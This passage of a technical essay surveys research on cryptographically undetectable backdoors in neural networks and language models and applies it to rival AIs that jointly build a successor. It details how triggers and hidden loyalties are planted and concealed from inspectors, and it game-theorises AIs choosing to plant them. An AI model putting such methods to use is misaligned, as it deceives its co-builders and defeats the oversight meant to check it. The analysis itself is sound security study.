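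The main test used the default method and 6,000 training examples. The network had 1,200 features and 64 inputs, 10 of which the key altered. The backdoored network classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for an honestly trained one. Adding the real key flipped 86.9% of the backdoored network's decisions, while adding a random fake key flipped 48.9%.

The real key sometimes failed because the layers were too thick. The program allowed the products to lie up to 0.1 from a half-integer, and over 1,200 features the errors could exceed the margin. When Collins and colleagues reduced the tolerance to 0.001, the real key flipped at least 99.8% of decisions with either method, and a fake key still flipped about half.

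Collins and colleagues compared backdoored and honest networks with six statistical tests. Three examined the first-layer weights, including a spectral test that found no outliers, and three compared the outputs. None detected a difference at the usual 5% level. This is limited evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect, because the tests also found no difference between two honest networks, which suggests that they rarely raise false alarms but doesn't show that they can detect a backdoor. None of the tests involved trying to solve the lattice problem, which may be an easy way to find a key that alters only 10 numbers. Collins and colleagues do not claim that networks of this size are secure, but they show that the trigger works and that a planter needs no special cryptographic software.

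Collins and colleagues also expected the backdoor to become easier to detect as the key altered a larger share of the input, but they saw no such trend when they varied the share from 8% to 50%. Based on the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues, detection should, if anything, become harder, because altering more numbers in an input of fixed size makes the underlying lattice problem larger.

### What the key is worth

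The Fourier backdoor is fully replicable, because the same vector k works on every input. A rival who recovers k by subtracting an unaltered input from its altered version has as much control as the planter. The rival can also prove the tampering by computing ⟨g, k⟩ for every direction g. In an honest network with 1,200 features, the chance that a given vector brings all 1,200 products within 0.1 of a half-integer is about 10⁻⁸³⁹. Even a rival who never sees an unaltered input may notice repeated use of the backdoor. Collins and colleagues point out that such use adds the same offset to many unrelated inputs, which could leave a pattern in the logs.

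A more basic weakness is that an efficient outsider can do better than the key holder, which Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing. A short calculation suggests how. In an honest network, if two inputs differ by a vector δ, the average over random directions of the cosine of the change in phase is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(2\pi\langle g, \delta\rangle)\big] = e^{-2\pi^2\|\delta\|^2}$$

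At a distance of 0.5, this is 0.007, so the features of the two inputs are almost unrelated. The main key in the 2026 implementation was about 6.3 long. A change that long scrambles the features whether or not it is the key, which fits the finding that a fake key flipped nearly half of all decisions. At that rate, an outsider who tried random vectors on its own copy of the network would usually find one that worked within a few attempts.

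The real key still has some advantages, because a single vector works on almost every input and the planter can use it without first testing it on the network. This would matter to a planter who had only one chance to act and couldn't run the successor beforehand. But a rival with a copy of the weights could run its own search, so the proof that the random numbers can hide a secret is more convincing than the argument that the secret gives lasting control.

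### A variant with ReLU features

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a second construction for a network with ReLU features, which replace negative values with zero. The network computes many such features from random directions, averages them and approves the input if the average exceeds a threshold, which is the only value that training sets.

The planter picks a secret direction s of length 1 that involves only a few of the input positions, and draws the weights so that their variance along s is 1 + θ instead of 1. To activate the backdoor, it adds a multiple of s to the input. This increases the spread of the sums that enter the features. ReLU discards the negative sums, so a larger spread gives a larger average output, and the network approves the input. The trigger can turn a rejection into an approval but not the reverse.

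To detect the backdoor, an inspector would have to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a direction of unusually high variance that involves only a few coordinates. Sparse PCA is hard if it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. In a network of 10,000 points where each pair has a 50% chance of being connected, nobody knows an efficient way to detect a planted clique of far fewer than 100 points.

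Unlike the pancakes, this backdoor raises the variance along the secret direction, but random variation hides the increase. In a large honest network with as many features as inputs, the highest measured variance is about 4 by chance alone. A spectral test would therefore miss a direction whose true variance was 1.5.

This key also gives its holder little advantage. For an ordinary input of length 1, the average feature is about 0.40, so a useful threshold must be near that value. With θ = 0.5, adding 3s to an input at right angles to s raises the average to about 1.52. But even in an honest network, adding any vector of length 3 at right angles to the input raises the average to about 1.26, because the average grows with the input's length. Anyone can therefore get an approval without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to optimise this construction, and it serves mainly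 to show that their method does not depend on cosines or lattices.

### Hiding from an inspector with unlimited computing power

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues described a backdoor that also works through the coins but leaves very little for even an unlimited inspector to find. It applies to networks of many layers, under three constraints:

- The first layer compresses n input values into m sums, using standard normal weights that training never changes. Engineers use random compression of this kind because it roughly preserves the distances between inputs.
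- The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances by very different factors. Training may otherwise change them freely. This rules out further compression, and also plain ReLU, which maps all negative values to the same point. A "leaky" version that multiplies negative values by a small number such as 0.01 is allowed.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values from 0 to 255 in an image.

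The planter chooses a secret pattern v, a list of n entries that are each +1 or −1. For each row of the first layer, it draws ordinary normal weights a and then adjusts them:

$$a' = a - \frac{\langle a, v\rangle - t}{n}\, v$$

Here t is a tiny random number, and the adjustment makes ⟨a′, v⟩ equal to t. With 10,000 inputs, ⟨a, v⟩ is typically about 100 in size, so each weight moves by about 0.01, which is small compared with the weights' standard deviation of 1. The planter then trains the rest of the network as agreed.

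Adding v to an input hardly changes any of the m sums, so the later layers receive almost the same numbers and produce almost the same output. The planter can also add v many times, which changes the input a lot but the output very little. This is a narrower power than flipping decisions, because the planter can't choose the output and can only keep changes of one particular form from affecting it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use such inputs to cause false positives or false negatives. For a successor, the danger depends on whether the planter could gain anything by hiding a change of that form, and they do not study such a case.

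### How distance and strength change with compression

Their main theorem bounds both the total variation distance between backdoored and honest models and the strength of the backdoor, the ratio that compares what outsiders can achieve with what the key holder can. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\text{distance} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}, \qquad \text{strength} \gtrsim \frac{2^{n/m}}{\beta\sqrt{nm}}$$

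where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The bound on distance holds against every inspector, while the bound on strength relies on the difficulty of lattice problems. For a network with 10,000 inputs and β = 1, the bounds are roughly as follows.

| Sums after the first layer (m) | Compression (n/m) | Distance, at most about | Strength, at least about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 4 | 0.5 | no useful bound |
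| 400 | 25 | 0.2 | 10⁴ |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 10²⁷ |
| 25 | 400 | 0.05 | 10¹¹⁷ |

Using 25 sums instead of 100 halves the distance and multiplies the guaranteed strength by about 10⁹⁰. Reducing the distance to one in a million would require a trillion input values for every sum. A planter can therefore easily make a backdoor very strong but can't make its statistical trace as small as cryptographers would like.

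The guarantee gets weaker as the network gets deeper. A leaky ReLU that multiplies negative values by 0.01 can shrink one distance 100 times as much as another, so each layer can reduce the guaranteed strength by a factor of 100. Ten such layers would reduce the 10²⁷ in the table to about 10⁷, which is still a very large advantage for the key holder.

### Experiments with clothing images

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes. The first layer of their network compressed each picture's 784 pixels into 256 sums. The network produced an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for similar pictures. A simple classifier using the embeddings identified the type of clothing with about 89% accuracy, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% when they shifted the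 pixel values towards grey to make room for the trigger.

They then added a magnified version of the secret pattern to a picture of an ankle boot. The network embedded the altered picture much closer to the original than it embedded another ankle boot. This shows that the mechanism works in a network that has learned something useful. But a compression of about 3 to 1 is too low for the theorem to guarantee much. The formula for distance gives about 0.57, before constants, and the one for strength gives less than 1. Bogdanov and colleagues leave estimating the actual distance for later work.

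In a separate experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues planted patterns in single layers with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 sums. The planted pattern changed the sums by a few times 10⁻¹⁰ in total, while the best of three standard search methods found patterns that changed them by 0.03 to 0.13. They put the strength at about 10⁹. This is more than the theorem allows for a layer of that size, because forcing the sums so close to zero makes the weights statistically different from honest ones. They think it plausible that no efficient test could detect this difference, but have not proved it. If the planted sums are too close to zero, however, LLL, an algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, recovers the pattern. They tested LLL on layers with up to 50 inputs and expect rounding errors to make it fail on larger ones.

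### The same inputs exist in honest models

The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues leaves so little trace because honest networks also contain patterns like v. Consider an honest first layer that compresses 100 inputs into 10 sums. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ patterns that add or subtract 1 at every input, and a typical one changes each sum by about 10. The chance that a given pattern changes a given sum by less than 0.02 is about 0.0016, and the chance that it does so for all ten is about 10⁻²⁸. About 136 patterns should therefore change every sum by less than 0.02, but they are useless to anyone who can't find them.

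The number of patterns that fit a layer also explains why planting leaves a statistical trace. A planter who picks the pattern first and then draws weights to fit it is more likely than the honest procedure to produce a layer that many patterns fit. A layer with 150 suitable patterns therefore comes up a little too often, and one with 120 a little too rarely. If every possible layer had the same number of suitable patterns, the two procedures would produce identical distributions. Most of the proof shows that this number varies little when the compression is high.

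An honest Fourier network with many features almost certainly has no short vector k that gives a near half-integer for every direction. The existence of k therefore distinguishes a backdoored Fourier network's weights from an honest one's, even though no efficient inspector can establish that k exists. The compressed network, by contrast, has suitable patterns whether or not anyone planted a backdoor, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that knowing one could even serve as proof of who trained the model.

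Co-builders could receive the same first layer, weight for weight, from either an honest random draw or a planter who had chosen v beforehand. The planter would know a working pattern, while after an honest draw nobody would. Examining the network could not distinguish the two cases, because the network would be the same in both. The co-builders would have to find out how the random numbers were chosen, or prevent any one of them from choosing the numbers alone.

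## How far the results reach into deep networks and language models

A successor that managed everything two powerful AIs own would be very different from a network with one hidden layer. It would probably be a deep network, and at least part of it might be a language model, which is trained to predict the next piece of a text. Whether the proofs apply to it depends mostly on what the inspector can see.

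The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues can be hidden in a network of any depth if the inspector can only send queries, because it runs beside the network and works with any classifier. Ngo and colleagues tried it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A standard 18-layer network classified 80.11% of the photographs correctly without a valid signature and 1.03% with one. But co-builders would have the successor's weights and could use them to find the signature check. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether anyone could plant a white-box undetectable backdoor, one that stays hidden even from inspectors who have the weights, in networks of many layers. Several groups have since tried.

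### Obfuscated networks

Kalavasis and colleagues use indistinguishability obfuscation to make a network unreadable without changing its outputs. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which one a scrambled version came from. The guarantee no longer applies if their outputs differ on even one input.

That is an obstacle for a planter, because a backdoored network disagrees with the honest one on every input that contains a trigger. Kalavasis and colleagues overcome it with a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a string twice as long that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one. Their backdoor stores one of these long strings and activates only on an input with a hidden seed that produces exactly that string. The input must also contain a valid signature, which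 makes the backdoor non-replicable. The planter knows such a seed because it generated the string from one.

The proof that nobody can see the lock has two steps.

1. Swap the stored string for a truly random one of the same length. An efficient inspector who noticed the swap would have broken the generator.
2. Now the lock almost certainly has no key at all. With seeds of 128 bits, the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a random string has a seed with probability at most 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A network whose lock can never open computes exactly what the honest network computes, so the guarantee of the obfuscator applies and no efficient inspector can tell the two apart.

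Neither step depends on how the network was trained, so the theorem covers any training method, as long as the network's output never jumps when its input changes slightly. To obfuscate a network, Kalavasis and colleagues convert it into a circuit of logic gates, scramble the circuit and convert the result back into a network. They can make the rounding errors from these conversions as small as they like.

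Cryptographers showed in 2021 that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is possible if certain well-studied problems are hard, but a method that is efficient in theory can still be too slow to use. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues still described them as far from practical in July 2026. This is less reassuring for a successor than for a bank, because a powerful AI would be planting the backdoor and might have found a faster method.

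The theorem also applies only if the honest models contain obfuscated circuits too, a requirement Bogdanov and colleagues consider contrived. A company might obfuscate its models to protect its secrets, but co-builders have much less reason to. Under Dai's proposal they give the successor all their information anyway, and each of them wants to study the successor before giving up its own resources. If either party refuses the obfuscation step, the theorem does not apply to their successor.

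### A second model inside a language model

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models. A sentence has no low-order digits to hide a trigger in, as a loan form does, so they propose steganography, the practice of concealing one message inside another. In their example, the prompt includes words that have a common misspelling. The correct spelling stands for 0 and the misspelling for 1. A 128-bit seed would need about 64 misspellings, which would be conspicuous unless the document were long and full of errors. They offer the scheme only as an illustration and assume that a suitable method exists.

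In this construction, the delivered network contains two complete language models, one honest and one chosen by the planter. The trigger switches the output from the honest model to the other, so it changes more than a single decision. This is the construction in the literature most relevant to a planter who wants to influence a successor, because the second model can be anything.

The language-model version omits the signature, and the same seed activates the backdoor every time. A rival who saw one triggered prompt and knew the encoding could therefore use the backdoor too. Kalavasis and colleagues leave a non-replicable version for future work.

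### Triggers that testing cannot find

In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues write in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that no efficient inspector can trigger the resulting backdoor, even with all the weights, but that it is not white-box undetectable.

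An inspector can find a backdoor and still be unable to trigger it. Suppose a model's weights apply a one-way function to part of the prompt and activate the backdoor only if the result matches a stored value. An inspector who finds this mechanism can read the stored value, but finding an input that triggers the backdoor would require inverting the one-way function, which is computationally infeasible.

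Such a backdoor defeats the usual way of testing a language model, in which testers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour, however long they search. The planter could still be caught if somebody noticed the cryptographic machinery in the model. That machinery might well go unnoticed among hundreds of billions of weights, but no hardness assumption guarantees that an inspector who looks in the right place will miss it.

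### Pretrained image classifiers

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (May 2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues claimed a proof of white-box undetectability for networks that people use in practice. Their planter takes an honestly trained image classifier and alters only its final layers. It adds random noise to some of the weights and hides a faint pattern under the noise. The pattern carries a signal through the layers to the class the planter has chosen. To find the pattern, an inspector would have to solve sparse PCA, the problem that also protects the ReLU backdoor of 2022.

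They prove that the advantage of any efficient inspector shrinks to zero as the layers get wider. They don't prove that it becomes negligible in the cryptographic sense, and they say such a proof is out of reach because some algorithms for sparse PCA, though slow, are still much faster than brute force. This makes the guarantee weaker than the one for signatures.

The experiments covered three architectures and three image datasets, with ten runs of each combination. The trigger changed each colour value by at most 24 out of 255.

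| Pictures | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Triggered pictures sent to the chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | Small convolutional network | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Small convolutional network | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
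| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Small convolutional network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The same altered pictures fooled the original networks much less often, between 0.3% and 28.6% of the time, so much of the effect comes from the planted pattern. The effect also varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points on traffic signs, so a planter would want to check its backdoor before relying on it.

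Choudhary and colleagues then ran three published detectors on ten backdoored and ten clean networks for each of the nine combinations. All three detectors try to reconstruct a trigger. Neural Cleanse searches among changes to the picture, FeatureRE searches among the network's internal features, and UNICORN searches in both places. The mean distinguishing advantage was 0.12.

| Detector | Backdoored networks flagged (of 90) | Clean networks flagged (of 90) |
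|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE performed no better than chance. UNICORN may have done better, since chance alone would produce a gap as wide as its 28 to 15 only about one time in forty.

Simply measuring accuracy works better than all three tests, at least on some of these networks. The clean networks were within 0.2 points of the originals in accuracy, while the backdoored ResNet-18 lost 8.5 points on CIFAR-10. If accuracy follows a bell curve across runs, with the spread that Choudhary and colleagues report, a rule that flags every ResNet-18 scoring below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored networks and almost none of the clean ones. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and once the layers are wide enough, the theorem rules out any efficient test with such an advantage. These networks are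 therefore evidently not yet wide enough for the theorem's guarantee to hold. The vision transformer lost only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, which is much closer to the undetectability the theorem describes.

The crude test fails if someone who downloads a classifier from a stranger doesn't know what accuracy to expect. Co-builders who agreed on the recipe can find out by training a comparison network themselves, if they have the resources.

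### The dispute over the reference

The clean networks in these tests were the original networks with noise added. In the 2022 constructions, the honest trainer drew the first-layer weights from a known distribution, so the proof could compare the planter's draws with honest draws. Nobody can write down the distribution of a network's weights after ordinary training, so Choudhary and colleagues made their own reference. They added the same noise to the original network as the planter does, but without the pattern. They proved that an inspector can't tell the backdoored network from this noised one.

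Eggen and colleagues object that this is a strong assumption, because the noised network no longer has naturally occurring weights. They add that the proof relies on ReLU, while many modern networks use smoother activation functions.

Choudhary and colleagues had already defended their choice by arguing that whether a network has a backdoor depends only on how it behaves. If the noise is too slight to change any decision, a clean network stays clean when noised, and a detector that flags backdoored networks must wrongly flag noised clean ones about as often. In their experiments, the noised networks gave the same answer as the originals on 97.17% to 99.97% of pictures, so the premise that the noise changes no decisions holds approximately.

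This argument works well for a public repository, where people upload models after altering them in all sorts of legitimate ways and the operators want to know which ones are dangerous. It is weak for co-builders, who want to know whether the agreed recipe produced the weights they have. If the recipe has no noise step, then adding noise is a breach, whatever the network does. The proof leaves open whether an inspector could detect the noise, and doing so might be easy.

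The planter could, however, persuade its rival to include a harmless-sounding noise step in the recipe. The noised network is then exactly what honest training produces, so the objection of Eggen and colleagues no longer holds. The proof then applies to the co-builders too, if the layers are wide enough. A party should be about as suspicious of a proposal to add unexplained noise as of a proposal to obfuscate.

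### Directions that a trained network already has

Eggen and colleagues describe another construction, also from May 2026. A network that distinguishes ships from trucks must represent the difference somewhere in its internal activity. They find the direction in that activity that separates the two classes, strengthen the network's response along it, and compute a change to the picture that pushes it from one class towards the other. The finished network differs from the clean one only in the weights of its output layer.

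Eggen and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, using 16 combinations of network and class pair. The backdoored networks classified between 85% and 100% of the triggered images as the intended class. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in every combination. They call the loss of accuracy negligible, which is fair for most of the vision transformers, but the ResNet-18 lost up to 9 points on images of tissue.

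They have not proved undetectability, but they conjecture that, for suitable settings, no practical test of one set of weights can rule out a natural origin with a useful chance of success, even if the inspector knows the direction and how much the planter strengthened it. This is somewhat plausible because ordinary training creates many directions of unusually high variance, so a spectral test would also flag honest networks.

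Two things weaken the conjecture for co-builders. First, it assumes that the inspector can't train clean networks for comparison, because Eggen and colleagues are considering a customer who lacks the data or the computing power. Rival AIs building a successor would have both, or could at least train smaller versions. Second, Eggen and colleagues can't say how much a planter can strengthen a direction before it becomes detectable.

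Their more striking claim is that every trained network contains directions usable as backdoors, so an attacker only has to identify one. They argue for this from what a classifier must learn, and support it with results from two architectures, but they don't prove it for all networks. The best evidence comes from their test of the triggered pictures on clean networks.

| Network and change of class | Clean network fooled | Backdoored network fooled |
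|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, car to truck | 91% | 95% |
| ResNet-18, deer to horse | 64% | 90% |
| ResNet-18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% |
| Vision transformer, one type of blood cell to another | 0% | 89% |

The backdoor adds little in the first row, since an outsider with the weights and some sample pictures could do nearly as well on an honest network. In the last row, the attacker's advantage comes entirely from the backdoor. If the claim is right, a successor can be vulnerable to a party that planted nothing, and proving that the training was honest would not remove the weakness. But both sides could then exploit the weakness, which makes it a less attractive way to cheat.

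Bogdanov and colleagues hide their backdoor in a compressing first layer. Theirs is the only white-box proof covered here that applies to deep networks and needs neither obfuscation nor added noise. They note that text already consists of discrete symbols, which their theorem requires. But the theorem also requires a first layer of random weights that training leaves unchanged, and language models ordinarily begin with a table of learned numbers for each word or piece of a word. The theorem would therefore apply to a language-based successor only if the co-builders chose an unusual design.

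### Loyalties that wait for a signal

In most of these experiments, the planter gets one wrong label at a time. A rival would want a more lasting advantage from a successor with a hidden loyalty, meaning one that honours the compromise until it controls everything and then works for the planter.

A loyalty that stays dormant until a secret signal arrives has the same structure as the backdoors in the theorems. The two-model construction of Kalavasis and colleagues is the closest match, because the second model could pursue any goal. The second model controls the network's output only while the signal is in the text the network is reading, but it could perhaps stay in control by copying the signal into its own notes. A single action might also be enough if it gave the planter's allies the right to rewrite the successor.

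In Dai's merger proposal, both agents shut down after the transfer, so the planter won't be around to send a signal. It would have to leave one where the successor will eventually read it. This is awkward with signatures because each is valid for only one message, so the planter would have to predict the message or leave a program running that holds the signing key. A fixed password is far easier to leave behind, but a rival that finds it gains the same power.

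The planter could do without a secret and make the loyalty activate at some event, such as the moment when the other side gives up its last resources, so that nobody has to send a signal. But a rival can guess such an event and stage it during testing, and no cryptographic proof covers a mechanism that responds to a public event. The planter would be relying on its rival being unable to stage the event convincingly, which may be reasonable given how hard it is to build a realistic test world for a capable AI.

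### Loyalties that are always active

A successor that favours the planter in everyday decisions leaves evidence in its behaviour. If it recognisably departs from the compromise in 1% of situations, 300 test situations have a 95% chance of including at least one departure, so the backdoor is not even black-box undetectable.

Small biases take more tests to find. Suppose the successor should split close calls evenly between the parties, but the planter's version decides 51 in 100 for the planter. An inspector who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the bias would need to test about 27,000 close calls. An AI could run that many tests. Knowing that the right figure is 50 is harder, because the parties' compromise may not be that precise. Honest training could also easily produce a small bias, so the injured party could measure one and know that the successor is unfair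 without knowing whether anyone cheated.

Researchers have searched language models for goals that someone planted. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score well with the automatic graders used in training, including exploiting the graders' mistakes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all uncovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The successful teams used several methods, including searching the training data and examining the network's internal features, so the result doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more.

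In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave the same problem to AI auditors. A single auditor found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many auditors raised this to 42%. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret political loyalties. The models do not admit to these behaviours when asked. Auditing agents did worse on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations than on those that had learned it from documents describing it. Training the models further not to confess made the behaviour even harder to find.

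The people who planted loyalties in these experiments used ordinary training and no cryptography, which made the auditors' task easier. If a loyalty were hidden cryptographically, an auditor without the key could not find it by testing the model's behaviour. Auditors of a successor might be far more capable than these, but that would help them only against loyalties that are not protected by a hardness assumption.

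### The results compared

| Result | Models covered | What the inspector has | What undetectability rests on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Outputs only | Secure signatures | Proof; Ngo and colleagues built it for deep image classifiers |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, coins | Networks with one hidden layer of random features | All weights | Lattice problems or planted clique | Proof; Collins and colleagues built the Fourier version |
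| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network after obfuscation; language models if a way to hide the trigger in text exists | All weights | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions | Proof only |
| Draguns and colleagues | Transformer language models | All weights | Not white-box undetectable; cryptography protects only the trigger | Cryptographic circuits built into transformer weights |
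| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers with fully connected final layers | All weights | Sparse PCA, with a noised network as the reference | Proof for very wide layers; 61% to 99.6% attack success; mean advantage of 0.12 for three detectors |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | All weights, but no clean networks for comparison | Conjecture | 85% to 100% attack success; Neural Cleanse found nothing |
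| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen, random, compressing first layer | All weights and unlimited computing power | No hardness assumption, but a small advantage remains | Proof; small experiments on pictures of clothing |

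## What a passed inspection is worth to a rival

Suppose two AIs have trained their successor, and one must decide whether to hand over its resources. It has all the weights, examines them for as long as it likes and finds nothing wrong. The theorems imply that this result should hardly change its view of whether the successor has a backdoor. If its rival also stood to gain by cheating, that incentive can be enough to stop the merger.

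### The premises

The argument for a failed merger has four premises.

1. At least one party controls some part of the training that the other can't check.
2. The agreed recipe allows a backdoor that inspection can't detect.
3. The inspector can't solve the mathematical problem that hides the backdoor.
4. Planting a backdoor gains a party more than it costs.

If all four are true, each party should expect the other to plant a backdoor, and a clean inspection gives neither a good reason to think otherwise.

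Whether a party has unchecked control depends on how the project is organised, which the builders can change. A party may need little control to plant an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for networks of random features, tampering with the random number generator is enough.

The premise about the recipe is proved for networks with one hidden layer of random features, obfuscated networks, networks whose first layer stays frozen, and wide networks whose recipe includes added noise. For other designs it is a conjecture. An ordinary deep network is not among the proved cases, because training changes all its weights. Eggen and colleagues write that a proof for such networks would probably need a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, which nobody has. They also argue that a proof would have limited practical value, since the detectors they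 tried failed. Their argument is reasonable for a customer who can only run existing detectors, but a rival AI could invent new ones, and only a proof would show that those fail too.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. That conclusion goes further than their theorems when the inspector has the weights, and they describe their white-box result as a proof of concept.

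The limit on what inspectors can detect depends on unproven hardness assumptions. There is also no proof or experiment showing that an AI would benefit from planting a backdoor. The papers on undetectable backdoors are mostly about customers who get models from strangers, and applying them to rival AIs requires reasoning about what each AI stands to gain. That reasoning would fail, for example, for agents that value keeping agreements for its own sake, although their rivals would still need some way to know that they do.

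### Suspicion after a pass

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the successor has a backdoor, and the inspection uses a test that passes 95% of clean models. If the distinguishing advantage is 0.01, the test passes 94% of backdoored models. Out of 1,000 such models, 700 are clean and 665 of those pass, while 300 have a backdoor and 282 of those pass. Of the 947 that pass, 282 have a backdoor, so a pass lowers the rival's estimate from 30% to 29.8%.

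The same calculation with an advantage of 0.12, the average that Choudhary and colleagues report for three existing detectors, leaves suspicion at 27.2%. In general, if q is the share of clean models that pass and a is the advantage, a pass changes the odds of a backdoor like this:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(1 - \frac{a}{q}\right)$$

| Test | Clean models that pass | Backdoored models that pass | Suspicion after a pass |
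|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of 0.01 | 95% | 94% | 29.8% |
| Advantage of 0.12 | 95% | 83% | 27.2% |
| Total of the squared weights, for a frozen layer that compresses 10,000 inputs into 100 sums | 51% | 49% | 28.8% |
| Accuracy, for the ResNet-18 that lost 8.5 points on CIFAR-10 | nearly all | 6% | about 2.5% |

The squared-weights test comes from Bogdanov and colleagues, who use it to show that their backdoor leaves some trace. In a layer without a backdoor, the squares of the million weights add up to about 1,000,000, give or take 1,400. Planting the backdoor lowers the total by about 100 on average, which is easy to miss in that much random variation. The percentages in the table use a bell-curve approximation. The accuracy check in the last row is a useful test, but it works only because that particular backdoor did visible damage.

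The figure of 0.12 probably overstates how well the detectors work. Choudhary and colleagues define the advantage as an absolute value, so a detector scores above zero even when it flags more clean networks than backdoored ones. Pooled over all their trials, the three detectors flagged 32% of backdoored networks and 27% of clean ones. At those rates, a pass would leave suspicion at about 28.5%. But 0.12 describes only these three detectors, and better ones could exceed it.

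Where a theorem sets a limit, running more tests on the same successor doesn't get around it. A hundred efficient tests, with a rule for combining their results, together make one efficient test, so the limit still applies.

A failed inspection can be more informative than a passed one. With an advantage of 0.12, a failure raises suspicion of a backdoor from 30% to 59%. But a successor would fail only about 9% of the time, and about four in ten of those failures would be false alarms.

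### The merger as a game

Whether 27% is low enough depends on what the parties can win and lose. Suppose each party gets 40 without a merger and 60 from an honest one. If only one party plants a backdoor, it gets 110 and the other gets 10. If both do, they get 30 each, because they fight over the successor and waste much of what it controls. These numbers are invented, but the order from best to worst seems plausible.

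| | B is honest | B plants |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | A gets 60, B gets 60 | A gets 10, B gets 110 |
| A plants | A gets 110, B gets 10 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

The victim ends up with less than the 40 it started with because it has given up its resources. Dai's clause for protecting whoever transfers first covers a rival that holds back its resources, but it doesn't help against one that plants a backdoor, transfers everything and takes control afterwards.

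With these payoffs, an honest party should merge if it puts the chance of a working backdoor at 40% or less. At 30%, its expected payoff from merging is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45, so it would merge without an inspection. A perfect inspection would raise the expected payoff to 54, because the party could refuse every backdoored successor and keep its 40. The test with an advantage of 0.12 raises it only to 45.8. The test with an advantage of 0.01 is worth nothing, because even a failed test would raise the estimated chance of a backdoor only to 34%, and the party would still merge.

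So far the 30% has been fixed, but a rival that can plant a backdoor chooses whether to do so. Planting gets A 110 instead of 60 if B is honest, and 30 instead of 10 if B plants, so A does better by planting either way. The same is true for B. Each party should therefore expect a backdoor and expect 30 from the merger, which is less than the 40 it already has, so neither merges. Passing the 0.12 test wouldn't change this, because it would only reduce a suspicion of 99% to 98.9%.

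#### When planting can fail

That result assumes that planting always works. Now let it work with probability r and cost the planter c, and suppose that after a failure the successor serves the compromise as agreed. An honest party facing a rival that will certainly try expects

$$60 - 50r$$

which is at least 40 if r is no more than 40%. The rival gains 50r − c by trying, so it refrains only if 50r is less than c. If c is 2, r must be below 4%.

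These thresholds are far apart. A safeguard that cuts a backdoor's chance of success to 20% makes the merger worthwhile for an honest party, but the rival will still try to cheat. Honesty becomes the rival's better choice only if the safeguard is much more reliable or makes planting a backdoor much more expensive.

It might seem that the risk of the other side planting too would discourage both. It does so only slightly. If each backdoor works or fails independently, planting against a rival that also plants gains

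$$r(50 - 30r) - c$$

At r = 50% and c = 2, this is 15.5, compared with 23 against an honest rival. Both would still plant.

The parties might also still merge while each tries to rob the other. When both try, each expects 60 − 30r² − c, which with c = 2 stays above 40 until r reaches about 77%. When only one backdoor works, one side gains what the other loses, so the merger destroys value only when both work. Undetectable backdoors therefore don't stop this merger unless they are also likely to succeed. This assumes each party values a gamble at its average payoff. An agent that needs a guaranteed minimum, or that gets nothing from any share below 60%, might refuse the same odds.

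#### Fines

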